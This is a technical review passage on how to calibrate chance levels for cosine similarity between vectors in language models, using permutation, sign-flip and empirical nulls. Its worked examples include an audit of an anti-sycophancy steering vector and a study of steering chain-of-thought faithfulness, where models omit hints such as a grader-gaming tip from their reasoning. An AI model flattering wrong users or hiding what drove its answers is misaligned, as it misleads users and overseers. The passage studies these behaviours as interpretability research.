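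Xing and colleagues used a permutation null to compare emotion vectors from text and from images. They fitted a rotation that carries the text vectors onto the image vectors for five emotions, applied it to the sixth, and counted the result as a correspondence if its cosine was more than two standard deviations above the permuted ones. All 27 comparisons from three of the image sources passed. For a fourth source, RAF-DB, a dataset of real faces, only four of nine passed, with cosines between 0.08 and 0.21. At a width of 4,096, even 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero by the 1/sqrt(d) baseline.

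A cutoff of two standard deviations assumes that chance cosines are roughly normally distributed, which may not be true when one or two directions dominate. Ranking the real value among the permuted ones avoids that assumption, though six emotions can be matched in only 720 ways.

### Unrelated concepts from the same pipeline

Mismatching needs many vectors on each side, so a researcher with only one honesty vector and one politeness vector can't use it. They can instead build vectors for many other concepts with the same templates, number of prompts, reference group and layer. The cosines between those vectors form the null distribution. This distribution includes similarity caused by the shared offset, the shared reference group and whatever low-dimensional region concept vectors tend to occupy, so comparing against it comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether two concepts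 are related.

The results in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) could provide such a null, although the paper does not compute one. For each of 27 concepts with two values, the researchers built a difference vector from counterfactual pairs and trained a linear classifier on the same activations. They then took the dot product of every difference vector with every classifier's weight vector, after normalizing both. As expected, the products were close to 1 when both vectors came from the same concept and lower otherwise, in models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. The 702 products between different concepts give the chance level for judging the 27 matches.

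Deciding which concepts are unrelated takes judgement. If the comparison set includes both "male versus female" and "king versus queen", their high cosine will widen the null distribution and make real relationships harder to detect. Researchers should choose the comparison concepts before looking at the cosines, because dropping pairs that turn out to be similar would make the null too narrow.

The cosines are also not independent. Twenty-seven vectors give 351 pairwise cosines, and each vector appears in 26 of them, or 7.4%. One odd vector, say from a concept whose prompts were all unusually long, could fill the whole top 5% of the null distribution. A bootstrap of this null should resample concepts rather than cosines, and exclude any pairing of a vector with its own copy. Recomputing the cutoff with each concept left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one concept.

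### Drawing vectors from the measured covariance

Another option is to estimate the covariance of the activations or of the single-pair differences, draw two independent Gaussian vectors with that covariance, and take their cosine. Each vector can be drawn without storing the covariance matrix by subtracting the mean from a sample of activations, multiplying each result by its own standard normal random number, and adding them up. The sum is a Gaussian vector with the sample's covariance, up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the cosine.

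These vectors have the model's anisotropy but no shared offset, so this null is suitable only if the real differences share no offset either. A small sample makes the covariance look too concentrated, as with the participation ratio, so the null is too wide.

Gaussian draws also don't reproduce rare, very long examples. In the earlier illustration, where 1% of the single-pair differences were 30 times longer than the rest, Gaussian draws match the wide spread of cosines between means over 1,000 pairs but greatly overstate the spread for single-pair differences.

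The same approach works for weight matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, wanted to know whether the attention heads of a small language model, which are the parallel units within an attention layer, read from the same part of the residual stream. They computed *M* = *W*ᵀ*W* from each head's weight matrix *W* and compared the results by Frobenius cosine similarity, which treats a matrix as one long list of numbers. Chance similarity is well above zero here, because the dot product of two such matrices can never be negative. For random weights, they derived

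$$E[\text{similarity}] \approx \frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d + d_{\text{head}} + 1}$$

where *d*_head is the number of dimensions that a head works in. Their model has *d* = 768 and *d*_head = 128, so the baseline is 128/897, or 0.143. A simulation with 1,000 pairs of random matrices gave the same number.

But heads don't use all 768 dimensions equally, because the activations vary much more along some than others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore weighted each head's matrix by the measured spread of the activations. For the baseline, they multiplied random matrices by the same spread and simulated again, since the weighted case has no exact formula. Repeating their approximation with unequal variances puts the participation ratio in place of *d*:

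$$E[\text{similarity}] \approx \frac{d_{\text{head}}}{\mathrm{PR} + d_{\text{head}} + 1}$$

If the activations had a participation ratio of 40, two unrelated heads would have a similarity of about 0.76. Someone who compared weighted similarities with the unweighted 0.143 would conclude that nearly every pair of heads overlaps.

### Why permuting coordinates cannot calibrate a cosine

Permuting coordinates means shuffling the *d* entries of one vector and recomputing the cosine. Each vector keeps its length and its outlier values, so this looks like a null distribution that respects the model's data. Its spread, however, has an exact formula. For vectors *u* and *v* of length 1, whose entries average *ū* and *v̄*, the permuted cosines satisfy

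$$\text{mean} = d\,\bar{u}\,\bar{v}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{(1 - d\bar{u}^2)(1 - d\bar{v}^2)}{d-1}$$

When coordinates are permuted, the variance of the cosine is at most 1/(*d* − 1). At *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation is therefore at most 0.0156, however many directions the model uses. Outlier coordinates can change the shape of the distribution, but not this limit. Chance cosines are large in real models because different vectors concentrate their length in the same directions, and permuting coordinates removes this overlap. The resulting null is close to the theoretical one, but takes thousands of simulations to estimate.

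Zeng and Wang used a version of this null. They gave language models a game in which the correct responses reverse without warning, and sorted the activations into eight conditions by context, response and outcome. To test whether the models represent context in a consistent direction, they split the conditions into two groups of four, paired each condition in one group with one in the other, and computed the four difference vectors. Their parallelism score is the average of the six cosines between those vectors, maximized over the 24 possible pairings. For the null, they permuted the coordinates separately in each condition and recomputed the score, including the search over pairings.

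Repeating the search is right, because choosing the best of 24 matchings raises the score even for noise. But a score above this null shows only that the conditions share some geometry. Difference vectors for unrelated variables could also exceed it if the activations vary mostly in a few directions. For decoding accuracy, which measures how well a classifier tells two groups of conditions apart, they shuffled the class labels instead. That leaves the activations unchanged, so this null does reflect their geometry. Their main comparison, between sessions in which a model inferred the rule and sessions in which it did not, doesn't depend on the coordinate null.

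### Searching many layers

Researchers often compute the same cosine at every layer and report the largest. If the layers of a 32-layer model were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 81% of the time. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so the actual rate is lower and a Bonferroni correction would be too strict.

The maximum statistic handles this without estimating the dependence between layers. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same relabelling at every layer, recomputes all 32 cosines, and keeps only the largest. The researcher then compares the real maximum with these maxima using the usual p-value formula. Because all layers share each relabelling, the null distribution preserves the correlations between them. If chance cosines vary more at some layers than at others, it helps to divide each layer's cosine by that layer's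 null standard deviation before taking the maximum. Otherwise the layer with the widest spread will supply most of the maxima.

Gröger and colleagues show that this correction can overturn a published trend. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and the other text. Studies that test it commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 layer pairs and two 80-layer networks have 6,400, so larger networks get a higher best match by chance. Many of the similarity measures also have a chance level that rises with the network's width.

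One correction shuffles the correspondence between inputs, recomputes the maximum score over all layer pairs, and sets every score below the resulting 5% cutoff to zero. It rescales the remaining scores so that a perfect match stays at 1. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures that compare the overall geometry of the activations, but it remained for measures that compare which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

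### Fitting the null to the observed scores

With thousands of scores of the same kind, one can estimate the null distribution without resampling. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed this in 2004 for large-scale testing in fields such as genomics. If most pairs are unrelated, the middle of the score distribution reflects chance, so one can fit a bell curve to it and look for scores far outside that curve.

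Wang needed an empirical null to map the connections between attention heads in GPT-2 small. Averaged over the three channels through which one head can influence another, 47% of head pairs scored at least two standard deviations above the theoretical null, so that threshold would have kept nearly half of the 28,512 candidate connections.

Wang therefore asked which pairs stand out from other pairs of the same type. The steps are:

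1. Group the candidates by channel and by the number of layers between the two heads, which gives 33 groups.
2. In each group, take the median score as the centre of the null distribution.
3. Estimate the standard deviation as 1.4826 times the median distance from that centre. For a bell curve this equals the ordinary standard deviation, and a few extreme scores hardly affect it.
4. Convert each score to a number of standard deviations above the centre, and that number to a one-sided p-value.
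5. Within each channel, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false connections among those selected, here to 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and selects the *k* smallest. Wang's map has 1,051 connections, or about 350 of the 9,504 candidates in each channel. The p-value cutoff is therefore near 0.05 × 350/9,504, or 0.0018, which corresponds to 2.9 standard deviations.

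When Wang replaced the robust estimate in step 3 with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the strongest connections inflated the estimated spread by up to five times, and 61% of the selected connections were no longer selected. A different robust estimate, based on the range of the middle half of the scores, selected 987 connections, 986 of which were among the original 1,051.

Wang found that the fitted spread for pairs of individual neurons was within 3% of 1/sqrt(d). The theoretical null was therefore adequate for neurons, although it was badly wrong for heads in the same network.

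If most pairs really are related, this method treats the relationship as chance and finds only the pairs that exceed it. It also assumes that chance scores follow a bell curve, which is wrong when one direction dominates. In the earlier example with 10% of the variance in one direction, the true standard deviation is 0.087, but the robust estimate depends on the sharp peak at zero and comes out at about 0.06. More than 5% of unrelated pairs lie more than three times that estimate from zero, compared with 0.27% for a bell curve, so a search over thousands of pairs would report hundreds of false connections.

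## How large is the gap in measured transformers?

In published measurements on trained language models, the spread of chance cosines is two to about forty times what 1/sqrt(d) predicts. The lowest and highest figures come from studies that compared different kinds of vectors, so neither applies directly to other comparisons.

### Adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B

Patrawala and colleagues found the smaller gap when they compared adjacent layers' contributions at different tokens. They used 2,000 tokens and layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which gives about two million cosines per layer. The cosines averaged −0.004 and had a standard deviation of 0.0327, which is 2.1 times the 1/sqrt(d) value of 0.0156. Their −0.1 cutoff is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, instead of about six.

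In these layers, the first 500 to 800 principal components hold 80% of the variance in a layer's contributions. If the variance were spread evenly across all directions, reaching 80% would take 3,277 components with unlimited data, but only about 1,580 in a sample of 4,096 tokens, the size used here. The contributions are therefore concentrated, but less so than the raw count suggests, which fits the effective dimension of about 940 implied by the cosines.

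The figure of 0.0327 applies to pairs of neighbouring layers. By the trace formula, it depends on how much the two layers write to the same directions. The spread could be wider for two contributions from one layer and narrower for contributions from distant layers.

Patrawala and colleagues caution that both nulls assume independent layers, which is false by design because each layer's input includes the previous layer's output. Rejecting independence therefore doesn't show that one layer corrects another. Better evidence comes from their intervention, in which they scaled one layer's contribution up or down before it reached the next layer, and the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent opposition after 5% of pretraining but did find it after 21%.

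### Three kinds of random vector against one steering vector

The largest figure comes from the *SteerCheck* audit, in which Luo and colleagues examined a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. The vector is a mean of paired differences at layer 28, where *d* = 5,120. They compared its effect with that of 960 control vectors, 320 from each of three families:

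- isotropic vectors, which point in uniformly random directions;
- vectors drawn at random within the space of the top eight principal components of the activations;
- sign-randomized vectors, rebuilt from the same pairs after flipping each difference's sign at random.

A long vector disturbs a model more than a short one, so they scaled the vectors to change the model's next-token predictions on neutral prompts by equal amounts. Then they measured how much each vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer, averaged over 128 test questions.

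| Control vectors | Sd of cosine with the steering vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | Draws that matched the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

In the middle row, the mean squared cosine is 0.114, so about 91% of the steering vector's squared length lies in the top eight components. This follows because a random direction within an eight-dimensional subspace has a mean squared cosine with a fixed vector equal to one eighth of the share of that vector's squared length in the subspace. If the steering vector were spread evenly over the residual stream, the share would be 0.16%. One likely reason for the concentration is the wording of the training pairs. The positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so the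 vector contains that contrast along with anything related to sycophancy.

Four sign-randomized vectors did at least as well as the steering vector, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. The threshold fixed in advance was 0.01, so the steering vector failed that test, although it beat every isotropic vector. Those four sign-randomized vectors had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the steering vector, so they were nearly copies of it.

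Across all 960 vectors, the effect rises with the cosine, and most of the rise comes early:

| Average cosine in group | Vectors | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
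| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the steering vector) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

Vectors perpendicular to the steering vector produce 29% of its effect, and vectors with a cosine of 0.3 produce 73%. Isotropic vectors all have cosines near zero, so beating them is a low bar. Luo and colleagues point out that they observed the cosines rather than assigning them, and that the groups mix three families of vectors that differ in other ways too. Within the sign-randomized family alone, the rank correlation between cosine and effect is 0.94. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the researchers measured the cosines after seeing the original results, by regenerating the random vectors from a saved seed.

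### Why sign flipping keeps the effect

A sign-randomized vector retains some of the original even though random signs average zero, and Luo and colleagues derive how much. Let *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ be the pair differences, *u* the direction of their mean, and *p*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ·*u* the part of each difference along that direction.

1. The sign-randomized vector is (1/*n*) Σ εᵢ*d*ᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
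2. Its component along *u* is (1/*n*) Σ εᵢ*p*ᵢ. This averages zero, and its standard deviation is the root mean square of the *p*ᵢ divided by √*n*.
3. Its length is typically the root mean square of the lengths ‖*d*ᵢ‖ divided by √*n*, because the products of different pairs carry random signs and average out.
4. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so √*n* cancels.

This leaves

$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(p_i)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

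*A*² is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along their mean direction. For the audited vector, *A* is 0.606 and the measured standard deviation is 0.577.

The real effect enters *A* through the mean. Write *m* for the length of the mean difference and *S* for the covariance of the differences around it. The average squared component along *u* is then *m*² plus the variance along *u*, and the average squared length is *m*² plus the total variance:

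$$A^2 = \frac{m^2 + u^\top S u}{m^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,S}$$

A strong, consistent effect makes *m*² large compared with the scatter, which moves *A* closer to 1. The sign-randomized vector is then mostly a random multiple of the original, pointing in the same or the opposite direction.

Adding pairs doesn't help, because the result doesn't depend on *n*. The cosine also has a minimum spread when the effect is absent. The steering vector and its sign-randomized version are sums of the same *n* differences with different signs. If those differences are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the cosine is the average of *n* random signs, so its standard deviation is 1/√*n*. With 100 pairs that is 0.1, regardless of *d*.

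Luo and colleagues then simulated 4,000 sign-randomized vectors in each of 21 cells, made up of three datasets at seven layers each:

| Dataset and model | *A* | Sd of cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.424–0.977 | 0.440–0.921 |
| Benign compliance, Qwen3-14B | 0.777–0.972 | 0.640–0.870 |
| Anti-sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.436–0.983 | 0.454–0.917 |

The correlation between *A* and the simulated standard deviation is 0.979, with an average error of 0.075. Their earlier formula, based on a signal-to-noise ratio, matched the audited vector by coincidence but failed across the 21 cells, with a correlation of 0.26. The new formula does better, though the cells are far from independent because they cover two related model series and layers of the same network. Where the effect dominates, *A* should be somewhat too high. For example, if the mean accounts for half of the squared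 length and the scatter is spread over thousands of directions, *A* is 0.71 and the exact standard deviation is 0.59.

The retained effect is likely to be worst for the most useful vectors. If all the differences have the same length, *A* is the root mean square of the cosines that Braun averages to get directional agreement, so it is at least as large as the directional agreement. Directional agreement tended to be higher for the datasets that steered more reliably.

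### What this does to a comparison of two concepts

Researchers may test the cosine *c* between two steering vectors, such as honesty and politeness, by randomly flipping the signs of the activation differences in both datasets. Each resampled vector is then a random multiple of the real vector plus scatter. If the two concepts' scatters barely overlap, the resampled cosine is *c* times a random factor between −1 and 1, so the null distribution widens in proportion to the similarity being tested.

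| Share of squared length due to the mean, in both datasets | Sd of cosine between a real vector and its sign-randomized version | Most standard deviations that *c* can lie from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, a true cosine lies at most 2.9 standard deviations from zero, whether it is 0.1 or 0.9 and whether there are a hundred pairs or a million. Ranking works better than counting standard deviations because, in this idealized case, every resampled cosine is smaller in magnitude than *c*, so the rank-based p-value can still be tiny.

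If the two real vectors are at right angles, *c* is zero and the retained effects don't widen the null distribution at all.

Shuffling the labels of unpaired groups has the same problem. If two equally large groups have means that differ by δ and the same covariance *S*, the covariance of the pooled activations is

$$S + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^\top$$

and every shuffled difference in means inherits its shape. A shuffle rarely divides the positive examples exactly evenly, so some of the real difference survives with a random sign.

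The spread of the null cosines depends on how the activations are paired, even though pairing doesn't change the steering vector. Suppose the squared distance between the group means equals the total variance within each group, and this variance is spread over thousands of directions. The cosines between shuffled vectors and the real one then have a standard deviation of 0.40. If a researcher instead pairs the same activations arbitrarily and flips signs, the standard deviation is 0.49. If the pairs are matched well enough that subtraction cancels three quarters of the variance, it is 0.67.

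### Removing the mean first

Subtracting the mean difference from every pair before flipping signs, or each group's own mean before shuffling, removes the effect from the resampled vectors and leaves only the scatter *S*. Ordinary sign flipping tests whether the labels are arbitrary, so that the whole dataset could equally well have come with the signs reversed. The version without the mean instead estimates how sampling noise of the observed size and shape would behave if the effect were zero.

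The second question is often closer to what a researcher wants to know, but the test gives only an approximate p-value, much like a bootstrap. This is because no rearrangement of the residuals can produce the real vector once the mean is subtracted. A mean over hundreds of pairs also contains little noise, so almost any consistent difference between the groups will be significant against this null.

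Balancing the signs has the same effect as subtracting the mean. In a later set of control experiments, Luo and colleagues flipped exactly eight signs in every block of 16 pairs. Any component that all the pairs share then cancels exactly, which is why, as they warn, their figures for retained alignment don't carry over to this design. The p-value also loses its strict justification here, because the real labelling, with no flipped signs, is not one of the balanced patterns. Under this design, a vector for continuing English text in French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while one for reducing toxic language passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

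### Pairs of different concept vectors

Neither study measures the cosine between two steering vectors for different concepts, which is the most common case. The closest substitute is the spread of cosines within a large collection of concept vectors. At least two such collections appeared in 2026.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, each defined against an opposite, such as "warmth vs coldness". For each concept, language models wrote 1,000 stories that express it and 1,000 matched stories that express the opposite, in five languages and ten genres. The vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations, averaged over all tokens except the first 50 of each story.

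The concept vectors from layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, scaled to length 1, have a participation ratio of 10.3. For unit vectors, this is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine over all pairs, so the root-mean-square cosine between vectors in this set is about 0.31. That is 20 times the theoretical null at *d* = 4,096. Four directions account for half of the vectors' total squared length, and 46 account for 90%.

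Sampling noise is not the explanation. Vectors built from separate halves of the stories had cosines of 0.994 or more with each other.

The same study also reports participation ratios in the hundreds, which measure how many coordinates of a single vector have a sizeable value. This number depends on the choice of axes and has no bearing on the cosines between vectors.

The average cosine in the collection, about 0.07 for random sets of concepts, depends partly on which side of each concept is named first. "Order vs chaos" and "spontaneity vs planned formality" point in roughly opposite directions, and reversing either name would flip the sign of their cosine. Reversals don't change the average squared cosine, so it is safer to report than the average cosine for concepts with no natural positive side.

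Many of the concepts are near-synonyms, which raises the typical cosine of 0.31, but probably only slightly. The vectors for warmth and empathy, for example, have a cosine of 0.94. Scherbakov and colleagues report 15 families of such concepts, with average cosines of 0.38 to 0.76 within a family. But those families contain at most 17,846 of the 536,130 pairs, or about 3%. A rough calculation from the family averages suggests that dropping all of those pairs would lower the typical cosine only to about 0.30.

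The rest of the overlap is more diffuse. The strongest shared direction holds 24% of the squared length and separates good conduct from bad, with trust and collaboration at one end and sabotage and exploitation at the other. Removing it would raise the participation ratio only to about 14. Whether overlap along this direction counts as chance depends on the claim. If the claim is that honesty and kindness are specifically related, the direction should be part of the null, because any two virtues would share it. If the claim is only that the two vectors overlap, the direction is part of the explanation.

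The pattern is similar in the other two models tested. The leading direction accounts for 25% of the squared length in Gemma 2 9B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's six leading shares imply a participation ratio below 12.

The second collection, from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, consists of concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B. Their cosine similarities have the standard deviation of 0.281 quoted earlier, which is 21 times 1/sqrt(d) and corresponds to an effective dimension of about 13. The vectors come from 500 ordinary words in 20 categories at layer 37, with one short prompt per word, whereas the first collection used thousands of stories. The strongest direction accounts for 18.4% of the variance and seems to separate concrete or factual words from vague ones. It has little to do with good and bad conduct, so the two collections are similarly concentrated but along different directions.

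Both collections include related concepts, so their spreads are wider than they would be for unrelated concepts alone. Few other measurements exist, and nobody seems to have published a more direct one, the layer-by-layer cosines between concepts chosen in advance as unrelated.

### The measurements side by side

| Model and layer | Vectors compared | Sd of cosine | 1/sqrt(d) | Ratio | Effective dimension, 1/sd² |
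|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layers 4–19 | Contributions of adjacent layers at different tokens | 0.033 | 0.0156 | 2.1 | 940 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 28 | Isotropic vectors with one steering vector | 0.014 | 0.0140 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 28 | Vectors from the top eight components with the same steering vector | 0.338 | 0.0140 | 24 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 28 | Sign-randomized vectors with the same steering vector | 0.577 | 0.0140 | 41 | 3 |
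| Gemma 3 27B, layer 37 | Pairs from 500 concept vectors | 0.281 | 0.0136 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 25 | Pairs from 1,036 concept vectors | 0.31 (root mean square) | 0.0156 | 20 | 10 |

The last column is a convenient conversion and doesn't describe the model as a whole. Qwen3-14B has three different values at one layer because each comes from a different family of random vectors.

The rows also differ in which vectors vary. In the Llama row, both vary and neither is used to construct the other, while the Qwen3-14B rows compare a fixed vector with random ones. The cosine with a fixed vector spreads more widely if that vector lies where the random ones concentrate. This is guaranteed in the sign-randomized row, because the fixed and random vectors come from the same pairs.

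The factor of 41 therefore describes the spread of cosines between a steering vector and scrambled copies of itself, so it is not the null for two unrelated concepts. If we used it to judge the similarity of honesty and politeness, we would dismiss a cosine of 0.9 as ordinary, since it is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero.

Replacing the fixed vector changes the spread of the cosines, even within the same dataset. For two independent sign-randomized vectors from the anti-sycophancy pairs, the shared component along the steering vector would alone give the cosines a standard deviation of at least 0.33. If one of the vectors came from a different concept's pairs, the spread would depend on how much the two datasets overlap, which Luo and colleagues did not measure.

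The two collections are the best available guide to the cosine similarity between unrelated concept vectors, and they suggest a standard deviation somewhat below 0.3. The factor of 2.1 from Llama describes layer contributions, which are a different population, so it is not a lower limit for concept vectors. Some pairs of populations in a trained network overlap less than chance would predict, as Wang found for attention heads.

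### How the gap varies by layer

A single number per model would be misleading even for one kind of vector. In the anti-sycophancy data for Qwen3-14B, the standard deviation for sign-randomized vectors ranges from 0.440 to 0.921 between layers 8 and 32. These values correspond to effective dimensions of about 5 and 1.

Scherbakov and colleagues compared concept vectors computed from Mandarin stories with those from the other four languages. Mandarin shifted each concept's vector by 9–12% of its length. The shifts for two different concepts had an average absolute cosine 10 to 15 times that of random directions, or roughly 0.12 to 0.19 in Qwen3-8B.

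Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, measured the participation ratio of raw activations at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop, some about 15 tokens long and others 500 to 600. At the full stop, where the token is always the same, the participation ratio rose and then fell in the early layers before leveling off. At the fourth token from the end, where the words differ between passages, it often had several peaks across the layers. Coherent text tended to occupy more dimensions than the same text with its words shuffled.

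Haim and McNamee measured single activations, and subtraction could remove much of the variation they found. But the sampling error in a difference between unpaired groups is spread across directions in the same way as the activations, so its effective dimension should change with layer, token position and prompt length in the same way. A null distribution estimated at the last token of short prompts may be wrong for vectors taken from the middle of long prompts, even at the same layer of the same model.

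## Which conclusions about similarity change when the baseline changes?

A wider null distribution mostly affects conclusions that rest on cosines between about 0.03 and 0.3. Smaller cosines can't be distinguished from chance under either baseline, and much larger ones can be under most baselines. The table divides three cosines by three standard deviations: the theoretical one at *d* = 4,096, the one Patrawala and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B, and the one from the earlier example where ten directions hold half the variance.

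| Cosine | Sd 0.0156 | Sd 0.033 | Sd 0.158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 18 | 3.8 |

Against the spread of roughly 0.3 in the two collections of concept vectors, even 0.6 is only two standard deviations from zero.

Two 2026 studies that use the theoretical threshold report cosines across this whole range. Nobody has measured the right null for either study, so recalculating their scores under wider nulls doesn't show that their results are wrong.

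### Text and image vectors for the same concept

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* compares steering vectors built from sentences with steering vectors built from images. The researchers used UniAR and two models of the same kind, Emu3.5 and Liquid. For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, they averaged the differences over 100 pairs of sentences and, separately, over 100 pairs of images. Their cutoff of 2/sqrt(*d*) is between 0.028 and 0.036 for these models. The cosines at the middle layers were:

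| Concept | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Depth | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Size | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Left–right | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Thirteen of the 24 cosines clearly exceed 2/sqrt(*d*), and UniAR's 0.03 for depth is about equal to it. With a standard deviation of 0.033, twelve are still more than two standard deviations above zero, two of them barely, at 0.07. With a standard deviation of 0.158, only three are: colour and emotion in UniAR and colour in Liquid.

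A standard deviation of 0.158 seems too large for cosines between unrelated text and image vectors, because eleven of the 24 cosines in the table are within 0.03 of zero. With that standard deviation, we would expect about four that close to zero, even if none of the concepts matched across text and images. The models keep text and images in separate regions, so a text vector and an image vector may overlap less by chance than two text vectors would. Most of the alignment in UniAR is therefore probably real. This argument is indirect because it assumes that the concepts with small cosines are typical.

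A direct check would be to compute the cosine between vectors for mismatched concepts, such as the text vector for emotion and the image vector for size. Eight concepts give 56 such cosines per model, and the researchers have released their vectors.

The study's main result doesn't depend on any baseline. The researchers added text vectors while the model generated images, and image vectors while it generated text. At UniAR's middle layers, the transferred vectors had on average 84% of the native vectors' effect on images and 74% on text. The correlation between cosine and transfer doesn't depend on a baseline either. The rank correlation was moderate overall, at 0.38. For text vectors applied to images, it was 0.76 in UniAR and slightly negative in the other two models.

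### Steering vectors for faithful reasoning

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied whether steering makes a model admit what influenced its answer. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with an added hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint was an appeal to a Stanford professor, a block of XML metadata, a way to game the grader, or an unethical insider tip. Their steering vector is the mean activation over responses whose written reasoning mentions the hint, minus the mean over responses that don't.

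They note that for random directions a cosine of 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations, which is true for the wider models, but at their smallest width, 2,560, it is 2.5 standard deviations. The table evaluates the cosines from their largest model, Gemma 3 12B, using a theoretical standard deviation of 0.016 and a larger one of 0.158.

| Vectors compared | Cosine | Distance from zero at sd 0.016 | Distance from zero at sd 0.158 |
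|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, XML and unethical hints, with each other | 0.49 to 0.82 | 31 to 51 | 3.1 to 5.2 |
| Stanford hint, on two question sets (GPQA and MMLU) | 0.78 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Stanford hint, real responses and templated ones | 0.80 | 50 | 5.1 |
| Grader hint with the other three | −0.13 to −0.20 | 8 to 13 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Stanford hint, on a third question set (BBH) and the other two | 0.04 to 0.15 | 2.5 to 9.4 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

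The conclusions in the first three rows still hold under a null distribution ten times wider than the theoretical one. If the null is instead the distribution of cosine similarities between difference vectors for arbitrary concepts, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3, a similarity of 0.82 is 2.7 standard deviations from zero, but 0.49 is only 1.6.

The last two rows would no longer be significant under the wider null, but the researchers never claimed alignment there. They describe the grader vector as unaligned with the others, even though its cosines are 8 to 13 theoretical standard deviations from zero. They seem to have judged alignment by eye, against a spread much wider than 1/sqrt(*d*).

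The researchers also report a vector trained on all three question sets pooled, which has a cosine of 0.91 with the GPQA vector. Part of that similarity comes from training both vectors on the GPQA questions, so neither null applies to it.

A cosine of large magnitude can also be hard to interpret. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, the grader and unethical vectors have a cosine of −0.84, which exceeds in magnitude every chance level considered here. Steering had almost no effect in that model, and the researchers decline to interpret the cosine.

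These vectors also come from different layers. The grader vector is from layer 7 and the others are from layers 12, 15 and 41, so its low cosines may only reflect depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions with their own versions at other layers. In four models, the absolute cosine was about 0.5 two layers apart and close to the random level eight layers apart, with one exception among the types of vector. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the vectors for all four hints at layer 24 from templated responses, the grader vector had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the others. The templates probably account for some of that similarity, since every hint's vector contains whatever separates the two kinds of template.

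### Claims that two vectors are nearly orthogonal

Papers differ on whether a cosine near 0.15 counts as alignment. The cross-modal study counts a concept with a cosine of 0.14 as aligned, while *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes vectors with absolute cosines of up to 0.17 as nearly orthogonal. Under the 1/sqrt(d) baseline, 0.17 is almost 11 standard deviations from zero in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

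When the null distribution is wide, a cosine of 0.15 may be ordinary for unrelated vectors. A cosine of 0.02 doesn't show that two vectors are related, but it also can't show that the model handles two behaviours separately, because later layers may respond in the same way to different directions.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* compares a steering vector that reduces sycophancy with a set of vectors for critical roles, built for another purpose. The role vectors achieved 68–98% of the sycophancy vector's effect, although their cosines with it were small. The researchers conclude that the vectors are geometrically separate and leave open whether they work through different mechanisms.

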